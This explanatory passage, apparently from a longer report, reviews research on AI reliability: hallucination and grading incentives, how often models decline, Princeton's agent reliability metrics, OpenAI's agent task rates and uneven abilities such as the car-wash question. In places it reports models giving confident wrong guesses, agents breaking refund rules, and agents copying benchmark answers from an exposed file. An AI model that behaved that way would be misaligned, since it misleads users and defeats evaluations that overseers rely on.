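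Kalai and colleagues also trace errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday from other birthdays. Under simplified assumptions, the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text estimates how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the text contains no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of this result, where "calibrated" means that the model's probabilities match the text it learned from. Such a model can still present a guess as a definite date, because that is how people write about birthdays. Later training could teach it to decline instead, but Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the limited success so far.

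### How often models decline

In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It tests four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The researchers also tried a simple filter, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree and declines to answer if they don't. The shares of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from the published average scores, and rounding may put them off by a point or two.

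| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with filter | Wrong with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Claude comes last on accuracy but second with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, because it declined a third of the questions. The filter removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that chose between versions on accuracy alone would reject it. Most of the remaining wrong answers are probably mistakes that a model repeats.

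Telling the models about a penalty of 1 improved all four scores under that penalty, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.18. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the filter, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although its instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

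Models decline much more readily when a question is about something that doesn't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified 200 invented species of microbe and were allowed to answer "NA". GPT-5 answered "NA" 97.5% of the time, Grok 4 96.0%, and the small Llama 3.2 3B only 8%. It may be easier to notice that a name is unfamiliar than to judge whether a half-remembered date is right. A model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on the invented names, so the test can't show whether a model declines at the right times.

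Newer models don't necessarily decline to answer more often. According to Live in the Future, a secondary source, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on a knowledge test in April 2026. But on questions beyond its knowledge, it reportedly gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten.

### Objections to the grading explanation

Stating a penalty for wrong answers reduced guessing on SimpleQA, but not to the level the rules called for, which suggests that models don't guess only because they expect no penalty. Kalai and colleagues could reply that training under right-or-wrong grading never rewarded models for recognising where their knowledge ends. In that case, the training has to change, not just the instructions. Their experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a more cautious system, but because it didn't train any models, it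 doesn't show that adopting the rule would produce one.

Developers can also make a model more cautious under the existing rules, since Claude Opus 4.5 declined far more often than the other three. Overconfidence may also have causes other than grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to fine-tuning that sharpens a model's probabilities and training on human ratings that rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid caution, which new benchmarks wouldn't remove. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all* suggests that customers would see a chatbot that often says "I don't know" as less advanced and use it less.

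Kalai and colleagues concede that stated penalties are artificial, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined also leaves out useful hedges such as "probably in the 1850s". Grading is a persuasive explanation for why cautious models do badly in rankings, but it is still uncertain how much of the guessing it explains.

### What people expect a model to get right

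Users would not need a model's stated confidence if they could trust its answers on tasks they find easy and check the rest. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, with models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4. They used tasks from ReliabilityBench: sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical text-processing jobs. They estimated how difficult people would expect each task to be and sorted the models' answers into right, wrong and avoided.

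Accuracy fell as tasks got harder, but the models also failed on easy tasks. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest tasks, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty. GPT-4 came closest to having a reliable difficulty range on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. The models also didn't consistently avoid more questions as the questions got harder, so there was no difficulty range in which a user could count on them either to answer correctly or to decline.

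Larger models and those trained to follow instructions gave more right answers, but they also gave wrong answers where earlier models had avoided the question. Much of that avoidance was output that nobody could interpret as an answer, not an admission of ignorance. Users therefore saw fewer obvious failures and more that looked plausible.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge the models' answers. The volunteers typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as right, according to Engadget. Easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify, were the only questions where the models made few errors and people missed few of them. People accepted many wrong answers even to questions they recognised as hard. Most of the volunteers weren't experts, so the results may understate how well a chemist would check answers about chemistry. The study left out reasoning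 models and models that use tools.

The evidence on newer models is less systematic. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same faults in OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the faults are. The SimpleQA results allow a rough comparison with one of the study's measures, the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than non-answers. By this measure, the problem was still common in late 2025 but not universal, with shares of about 97% for Gemini 3 Pro, 92% for Grok 4, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5.

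Current models may have ranges of questions they answer without error, which the models of 2024 lacked. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, made no mistakes in most question families of Humanity's First Exam. But each family had only 24 attempts, so a perfect score shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least about 88%. Users would also have to recognise which kinds of question belong to the families where the model did make mistakes.

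### Generalizing from one success

People usually judge a model from a few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other, so the researchers selected more pairs where a change was likely. The changes were regular enough for a language model to predict.

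The researchers then used these predictions to choose the questions that people would trust various models to answer. Larger models did better on these questions when mistakes had minor consequences. When the consequences were serious, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident about what else the models could do.

A more capable model can do worse in this way even if it answers every question that the weaker one can. In an example from the study, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user correctly limits the weaker model to 100 arithmetic questions, but trusts the stronger one with 100 questions of each of the three kinds. The weaker model gets all 100 right. The stronger one gets 200 right and 100 wrong, which is worse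 if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

The survey doesn't show how people's expectations change after months with the same model, and GPT-4 is now far out of date. The survey also tested people's reactions to a single answer without any sign of the model's confidence, and chatbots often give no such sign in practice. UC Irvine (2025) describes research by Mark Steyvers and colleagues on the gap between what models know and what people think they know, and notes that chatbots don't automatically express their uncertainty in words. A model could therefore distinguish its good answers from its bad ones well, even when its users can't.

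Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking altogether if models are right often enough. That can be reasonable, depending on what an error would cost. Suppose an office has 100 letters, one of which contains an error, and checking them all costs $500. Checking is not worthwhile if the error would cost $100, but it is if the error would cost $10,000.

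## Whether reliability rises with capability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the faults described so far won't disappear as models improve unless reliability is worked on separately, because it is independent of capability and two years of better models have brought only small gains in it. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* goes further, predicting, based partly on their results, that unreliability will hold AI back for a long time.

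Part of this is true by arithmetic, since Models A and B from the section on consistency both average 90% but only one of them fails at random. It is harder to show that reliability improves little as accuracy rises, because accuracy already includes some reliability. If an agent used to solve a task in 60% of attempts and now solves it in 95%, the whole gain in accuracy comes from greater dependability at something it could already do.

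### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that had no known errors. They divide reliability into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Safety here means only that the agent follows the rules and does little damage when it breaks them.

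Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. To measure robustness, the researchers then introduced three kinds of disturbance:

- GPT-4o rewrote each request five times the way people really type, with abbreviations, typos and missing capitals.
- Software made some tool calls fail, mostly with timeouts, server errors and refusals to accept more requests.
- Tools returned the same information in another format, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

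Each robustness score is accuracy with the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the attempt for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

The overall score is

$$R=\frac{R_{\text{consistency}}+R_{\text{predictability}}+R_{\text{robustness}}}{3}$$

Consistency is the average of how similar repeated attempts are in their outcomes, in the actions the agent takes, and in the time and money it uses. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The Brier score makes up a third of the overall score, while similarity of outcomes makes up a ninth, the same share as similarity in time and money used.

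### Scores of weak and strong agents

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes all twelve metrics for every agent, apparently as averages over the two benchmarks. The table compares the five least accurate agents (33% accuracy on average) with the five most accurate (77%).

| Metric | What a high score means | Least accurate five | Most accurate five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Repeated attempts end alike | 0.71 | 0.81 |
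| Action types | Attempts use the same mix of actions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Action order | Attempts use them in the same sequence | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Resources | Successful attempts cost about the same | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Faults | Accuracy survives failing tools | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Environment | Accuracy survives new data formats | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Prompt | Accuracy survives a paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Calibration | Confidence matches the success rate | 0.54 | 0.86 |
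| Discrimination | Confidence is higher on solved tasks | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Brier (reversed) | Confidence is close to the outcome | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Harm | Broken rules do little damage | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Reliability improves less than accuracy between the weak and strong agents, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the raw scores. Accuracy rises from 33% to 77%, while the overall reliability score rises from 0.73 to 0.85. The weak agents start much closer to the maximum on reliability, which leaves less room for improvement. The strong agents close 66% of the weak agents' distance from a perfect score on accuracy and 44% on reliability.

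About 70% of the rise in the overall score comes from predictability, the dimension most dependent on accuracy. An agent that always reports 95% confidence, whether it is right or wrong, has a reversed Brier score of 0.39 at 33% accuracy and 0.79 at 77%. The real agents' score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, a smaller gain than that agent would have made. The average of the other two dimensions rose only from 0.82 to 0.87. This supports the view that reliability has improved slowly, but it also means that the overall score is a poor measure of anything separate from accuracy.

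### Repeated success and repeated failure

Outcome consistency has the opposite fault, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. The weakest agent in the tracker solves 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80, while GPT-5.5 solves 71.1% and scores 0.71. An improving agent often solves a task some of the time before it solves it every time, so its consistency score can fall as it becomes more useful. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more possible routes to a solution. Part of the reason could also be that smaller models fail more tasks consistently.

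A user is more likely to ask whether a task that worked once will work again. The published scores are enough to estimate this. If *a* is an agent's accuracy and *C* its outcome consistency, the chance that it fails on the next attempt at a task it has just solved is

$$\frac{5}{16}\times\frac{1-C}{a}$$

The factor 5/16 converts the score back to the variance it was computed from and corrects for having only five attempts per task. The result is 13% for GPT-5.5 and 37% for the weakest agent, so GPT-5.5 is much more likely to repeat a success despite its lower consistency score. The five most accurate agents repeat a success 92% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the five least accurate.

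Some of that difference reflects higher accuracy, since an agent with the same chance of success on every task would repeat its successes exactly as often as it succeeds overall. The source of the improvement makes no difference to the user. Strong agents repeat their failures less often, succeeding on the next attempt after a failure about 25% of the time, compared with 14% for weak agents. This is the error incoherence described by Hägele and colleagues, and it fits their conclusion that greater capability doesn't reliably make a model's remaining errors more systematic.

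Scores for how consistently an agent acts hardly change with accuracy. Agents choose similar types of action on each attempt but vary the sequence, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern and attribute to unstable planning. But the two metrics would differ even without a planning problem. If an agent only runs searches, four on one attempt and two on the next, it scores 1 for action types and 0.5 for action order, although the order can't vary when there is only one type of action. Varying the sequence may also be harmless, or even useful when the usual route is blocked. The variation matters most when someone has to audit the steps.

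Costs also vary a good deal. Individual agents' resource scores range from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds roughly to a standard deviation of between 21% and 39% of the average cost.

### Disturbances and broken rules

Eight of the 15 agents, including the weakest, have a perfect score for handling faults. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents can handle technical failures but have trouble with paraphrases.

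The fault test may just be easy. In the paper's pseudocode, the software interferes with 20% of tool calls but then retries each one up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about one time in ten. If the real software works the same way, an agent would see a fault in only about 2% of its calls, and it could then try again. The study therefore provides little evidence about how agents behave when a service is down for an hour. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they test only some of the disturbances an agent would meet in practice.

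Paraphrases separate the agents better, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. These scores have almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.12 across the 15 agents), so of the faults in the study, sensitivity to wording seems the most likely to persist as capability rises. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the request can lead an agent to a different web search, while on τ-bench only a few sequences of actions make sense.

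Some of the loss may come from paraphrases that change the meaning. In one example from the paper, a traveller's three checked bags become three bags "with me", which an agent could reasonably take to mean hand luggage. That example comes from a stronger level of rewriting than the main results use, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases at both levels. The cap at 1 also lowers the scores slightly, because an agent that happens to do better on the paraphrases gets no credit for it.

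Strong agents break rules less often. In the airline tasks, the most common violations are wrong charges and refunds. Accuracy and reliability overlap here too. One of the GAIA rules forbids stating false information as fact, so a wrong answer can count as a violation. The judge evidently didn't apply this rule every time, since one agent with 46.7% accuracy has a compliance score of 0.97.

The severity of violations shows no clear trend. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but in the tracker, 10 of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or less, which means their average violation is "medium" or worse. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of its tasks provides very few cases from which to judge severity.

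### Few tasks and one harness each

There are only 26 airline tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points. The small number of tasks affects discrimination most, because an agent with 80% accuracy fails only about five of them. If that agent's confidence were unrelated to its success, its expected discrimination score would be 0.5, with a standard error of 0.06 to 0.15 depending on how similar its five attempts at each task are. That error is as large as many of the differences between the models.

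Rabanser and colleagues also used a single harness for each benchmark. The harnesses allowed ten minutes for a GAIA task and five for an airline task, so an agent that reasoned much longer on one attempt than on the next could look inconsistent because it ran out of time. The team connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that the company encourages developers to replace. If that interface dropped the models' private reasoning between calls, as the standard harness did on ARC-AGI-3, the models' scores could be too low.

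The harness for GAIA had more serious problems in the preprint. Agents could open a file that contained the answers, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and look up copies of the answers online. Every task with a spreadsheet failed because a piece of software was missing. Both problems inflate consistency, since an agent that copies the answer always succeeds and an agent that can't open the spreadsheet always fails. The team fixed these faults for the final version.

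The preprint's faulty consistency formula scored any task with mixed results as zero, so four successes out of five counted as no better than an even split. Normal Tech's *New Paper*, the team's article about the earlier version, reports modest gains in reliability over 18 months. According to Princeton, that trend holds after the corrections and with the newer models included. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

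A single model's consistency can differ greatly between the two benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other. The lower score is presumably for GAIA, because agents are generally less consistent on its open-ended tasks.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

An agent that always succeeds is also consistent and is right to be certain every time, so in principle researchers could achieve reliability by working only on capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy but regard it as "practically vacuous". Agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep replacing the benchmarks that agents master with harder ones. In the meantime, it matters whether an agent's failures are confined to a known set of tasks or could happen on any task.

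The reply works better for some users than for others. An airline that uses agents for refunds gives them much the same job every year, so a better model brings it closer to the limit where accuracy guarantees consistency. Claude Fable 5 is already close, averaging 99.4% on the Japanese telecom tasks. A research laboratory that gives each better model harder work may never reach that limit.

The tracker only partly supports the claim that equally accurate agents differ in reliability. Three agents with accuracies between 79.0% and 80.0% have almost the same overall reliability score, at 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. Across all 15 agents, the overall score has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy, so an agent's accuracy predicts its overall score quite well.

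The individual metrics show differences that the overall score hides and that would matter to a company choosing between the agents. Among the same three agents, discrimination is 0.66, 0.65 and 0.54. The agent that scored 0.54 is the most accurate in the study, but its confidence is little better than chance at picking out its failures. Two agents with accuracies near 50% have outcome-consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67.

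The disagreement is also about what "reliability" means. In classical engineering, it is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a given time under given conditions. By that definition, an agent that always fails has a reliability of zero, so capability and reliability can't be fully separate. Rabanser and colleagues decided against this definition because nobody can yet list the conditions an agent will meet, or agree on what counts as a failure when an agent gets the right result in an unsafe way.

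### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI estimates how often agents complete its researchers' real tasks without help. Figures it published in November 2026 show that the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The success rate falls less on the longer tasks than it would if the chance of failure stayed constant throughout a task. A constant chance would lower it from 46% on the shorter tasks to 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate on the longer ones is 35%. A mix of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, as it does in METR's data.

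The rates vary widely by kind of work. Some come from OpenAI, and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds the rates for technical questions and for building environments.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
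| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Broader categories show the same order. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure between August and October. It adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

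Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the average success rate can change even if the agents don't. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the work, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47%. OpenAI warns that such a change may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The mix could easily have changed, because agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. The published figures could also understate the improvement, if researchers gave better agents harder tasks.

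Even with a fixed mix, these figures would measure only accuracy. They don't show whether an agent that launched a training run correctly once could do it again. OpenAI could test this by taking a random sample of the tasks from March, restoring the files to their original state, and having the March and October agents attempt each task several times.

The level of success is informative even if the trend is uncertain. Naam estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI's agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

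Researchers still value the agents highly. When OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This fits a distinction Rabanser and colleagues draw between agents that assist people and agents that replace them. An agent that fails half the time can greatly help a researcher who reads its work before using it, but it would be useless for issuing refunds unsupervised.

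### Which kinds of reliability have improved

Calibration and rule compliance have clearly improved, and stronger agents are much more likely to repeat a success. All of these improvements are partly due to higher accuracy, and the study can't show how much would remain without it. Users still benefit from them, so the general claim that reliability lags behind capability is too strong.

The claim is better supported for discrimination and sensitivity to wording. The most accurate agents are only slightly better on either, and individual agents differ more from one another than strong agents differ from weak ones. Costs and the order of actions also vary about as much as before.

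For faults and changes of format, most scores are too close to the maximum to show a trend, and the severity scores are based on too few violations. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Google has since reported significant progress on Humanity's First Exam, which measures repeated success, but only on elementary questions. Nobody seems to have published scores on the twelve metrics for an agent running on a late-2026 model.

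## Why ability is uneven

A model can prove a theorem and then miscount the mugs in a photograph. Researchers attribute this unevenness to misleading cues in the question, gaps in the training text, rewards that cover only some tasks, and limits on what a model can perceive. Each cause explains only some of the failures.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked the chatbots Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home.

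Later that month, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for the company Opper (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On a single run, 42 wrongly said to walk, all for the same reasons, that the distance is short and walking saves fuel. He then asked each model ten more times.

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models were right on all ten repeats, and GPT-5 was right on seven. Some correct answers had absurd reasons. Perplexity's Sonar first said, correctly, that the user should drive, but because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument on all ten repeats but wrongly concluded that the user should walk.

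Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% correctly said drive, which beats 46 of the 53 models. The question may be ambiguous, since walking makes sense if someone else is bringing the car, as one model's answer in an Opper poll noted. That could explain some of the people's wrong answers, though so could careless clicking. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the models' wrong answers, because the reasons they gave were about distance and fuel, not a second driver.

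### How much the distance counts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the effect of distance in seven open-weight models. For each distance *d*, they computed the score

$$s(d)=\log P(\text{walk})-\log P(\text{drive})$$

which is positive when the model prefers walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

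If a model took proper account of the car, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

The shift *δ* was between −2.0 and −10.1, so the need for the car multiplied the odds of driving by between 7 and 24,000. At short distances, that wasn't enough to outweigh the preference for walking. The six models didn't switch to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B, the exception, got the car wash right because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, with a shorter distance and a written explanation, the same model was right once in ten runs.

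Li and colleagues also replaced either the distance or the goal in the prompt to see which mattered more. Distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as the goal when the replacement contradicted the original text, and 1.2 to 19 times as much when the replacement was neutral. The exact ratio therefore means little, and the researchers base their conclusions on the curves.

A model can also answer "drive" without taking the car into account, if it always picks the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two, such as "couch" instead of "lamp", so that a hidden condition applies in only one version. They kept only pairs where human raters clearly agreed on the right action, which removes most of the ambiguity. Ten models, as they stood in July 2026, answered each version seven times.

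| | Takes the precaution when needed | Takes it when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models more often applied a condition that didn't hold than missed one that did. They missed conditions mostly in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. In these scenarios they chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they correctly said drive only 46% of the time on average.

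The car-wash failure was therefore still common in mid-2026, even without the ambiguity. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra. A newer model's correct answer to the original question would prove little, because the question went viral and may be in that model's training data.

A strong distance cue explains why models overlook the car, but not why they also take unnecessary precautions or why a short distance is such a strong cue. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers on which models averaged 40% for hidden physical conditions, suggests that the cue is strong because people do walk to nearby destinations in most everyday situations, and models have learned this from an enormous number of examples.

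### Familiar tasks and familiar answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that training models to guess the next word would make them worse at rare tasks than at common ones of equal complexity. It also predicted that they would do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text. Both effects should appear even on tasks with exactly one right answer.

Suppose a model is decoding a cipher and the letters favour the correct word over a more common one by 20 to 1. If the common word is 50 times as frequent in that kind of sentence, the combined odds favour the wrong word by 5 to 2. Weighing frequency this way is sensible for predicting ordinary text, but the cipher has only one solution.

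McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested whether reasoning models still do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable solutions, but only 47% of those with the least probable.

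The effect of rare tasks was smaller. o1-preview sorted ordinary lists of words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order. It did clearly worse at the reverse order only when all the words began with *i*, which makes sorting harder. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens than for first letters. Training for reasoning had weakened the effect of familiarity but had not removed it.

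That model is now two years old. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on olympiad problems in scrambled text, which suggests that unfamiliar formats affect the best models much less. But that test didn't vary how probable the answer was, so it doesn't show whether that effect, the larger of the two, has disappeared.

### A model trained on one puzzle

Nobody outside the companies can inspect the training text of a commercial model. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A program solved a million random boards. Bhatia wrote each starting board and its solution as a sequence of tokens, and the model learned to predict the program's moves.

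The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with the same moves as the program. It can't have memorised them, since there are over ten trillion possible boards. Yet it failed on a board one move from the solution. Given a board that was already solved, it made several moves and then chose a tile that couldn't move. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is easy, meaning within 20 moves of the solution. There was therefore roughly a 72% chance that the training set contained none, and only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the 3,000 test boards included one. The model would have scored 99.9% on a randomly drawn benchmark, which would have missed the failure.

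Every training solution passes through a board one move from the end, but only after many earlier moves. The model seems to have learned to continue the program's solutions without learning a rule that applies to every board. That partial rule can solve almost every random board, and if a person did this, people would take it as proof that the person understood the puzzle.

Bhatia's model shows that learning by imitation can produce uneven ability, but it doesn't show how much of the unevenness in commercial models comes from imitation. Those models' training text includes plenty of easy questions, and counting a few objects is a common task, so unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain failures on such tasks. Familiarity also doesn't easily explain success on new research problems, whose solutions weren't in the training text. Reinforcement learning is a more likely source of that ability.

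### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning depends on answers that a program can check, but a program can't easily check whether a business plan is sensible or whether a reply addresses what the user meant. If models improve most on the tasks that can be checked, they will become excellent at mathematics and programming while other abilities lag.

The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) found that models did best on concepts related to programming, data handling and being helpful, and worst on those related to time, polite refusal and setting boundaries. METR's finding that models do worse on work that requires judgement also fits. But the training text contains a lot of code, so familiarity would also explain some of these results.

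The reward explanation also doesn't account for the failures people find most surprising, such as misreading a clock or miscounting mugs. A program could draw any number of clocks with known times, or scenes with a known number of mugs, and reward a model for reading them correctly. Developers may not have thought such tasks worth the cost, or they may have tried them with little success. They publish too little about their training for outsiders to know which. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with rewards for different kinds of task and see whether their strengths and weaknesses change to match.

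### What reaches the reasoning

Good reasoning can't make up for misreading the question, and vision accounts for most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect by giving models the same puzzles as text and as images. Each of the 480 puzzles in ConceptARC, the paper's benchmark, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the text version, each colour is a number.

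| Model, at medium effort | Text | Image | Image, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who worked from images, scored 73.0%. The models often got even the size of the grid wrong, and o3 partly made up for this by writing programs to analyse the image. Every cell of the answer must be correct, so a model that reads each cell with 97% accuracy would copy a ten-by-ten grid perfectly only 5% of the time.

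Tokenization can also hide information from a model. A model receives a word such as "strawberry" as one or more tokens rather than as separate letters, which makes the letters harder to count. But tokenization doesn't explain every counting error. Ríos-García and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the kind of item a model was counting, and that further training on data unrelated to counting changed which kinds the models counted well. Such training normally leaves tokenization unchanged, so at least part of the problem must come from what the models had learned.

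None of these limits explains the car-wash answers. The question has no image to misread and, at about 20 words, is too short for attention dilution to matter.

### Missing understanding or a lapse

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction between competence and performance, which comes from linguistics and psychology, to failures like these. Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is how that ability shows on a particular occasion. A child may understand that other people can hold false beliefs but fail a test of that understanding because the question is confusing. Competence is harder to establish than capability, because a model can succeed for the wrong reason.

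Beger and colleagues asked the models to state the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked on the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary. When the puzzles were given as text, the models captured the intended idea considerably less often than people did, so their scores overstated their ability at this kind of abstraction. When the puzzles were given as images, many of the stated rules were right even though the final grids were wrong, so the scores understated that ability.

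To identify a lapse, a tester can remove whatever else the task demands and see whether the model then succeeds. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) credits the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf with this distinction between incapacity and "auxiliary demands". Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tried the method on requests that hide an impossible premise among irrelevant numbers, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models but avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. (The researchers had selected requests that a strong model failed, so everyday failure rates should be much lower.)

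Wu and colleagues then asked four models about the same facts without the misleading request. The models recognised the impossibility in more than 90% of the cases retested, and the researchers concluded that the models had the knowledge but didn't use it. However, the retest covered only cases in which the model had noticed the problem in its first reply and gone along with the request anyway. For Claude Opus 4.6, those made up 13% of its replies. The retest left out another 41%, in which it carried out the task without mentioning the problem.

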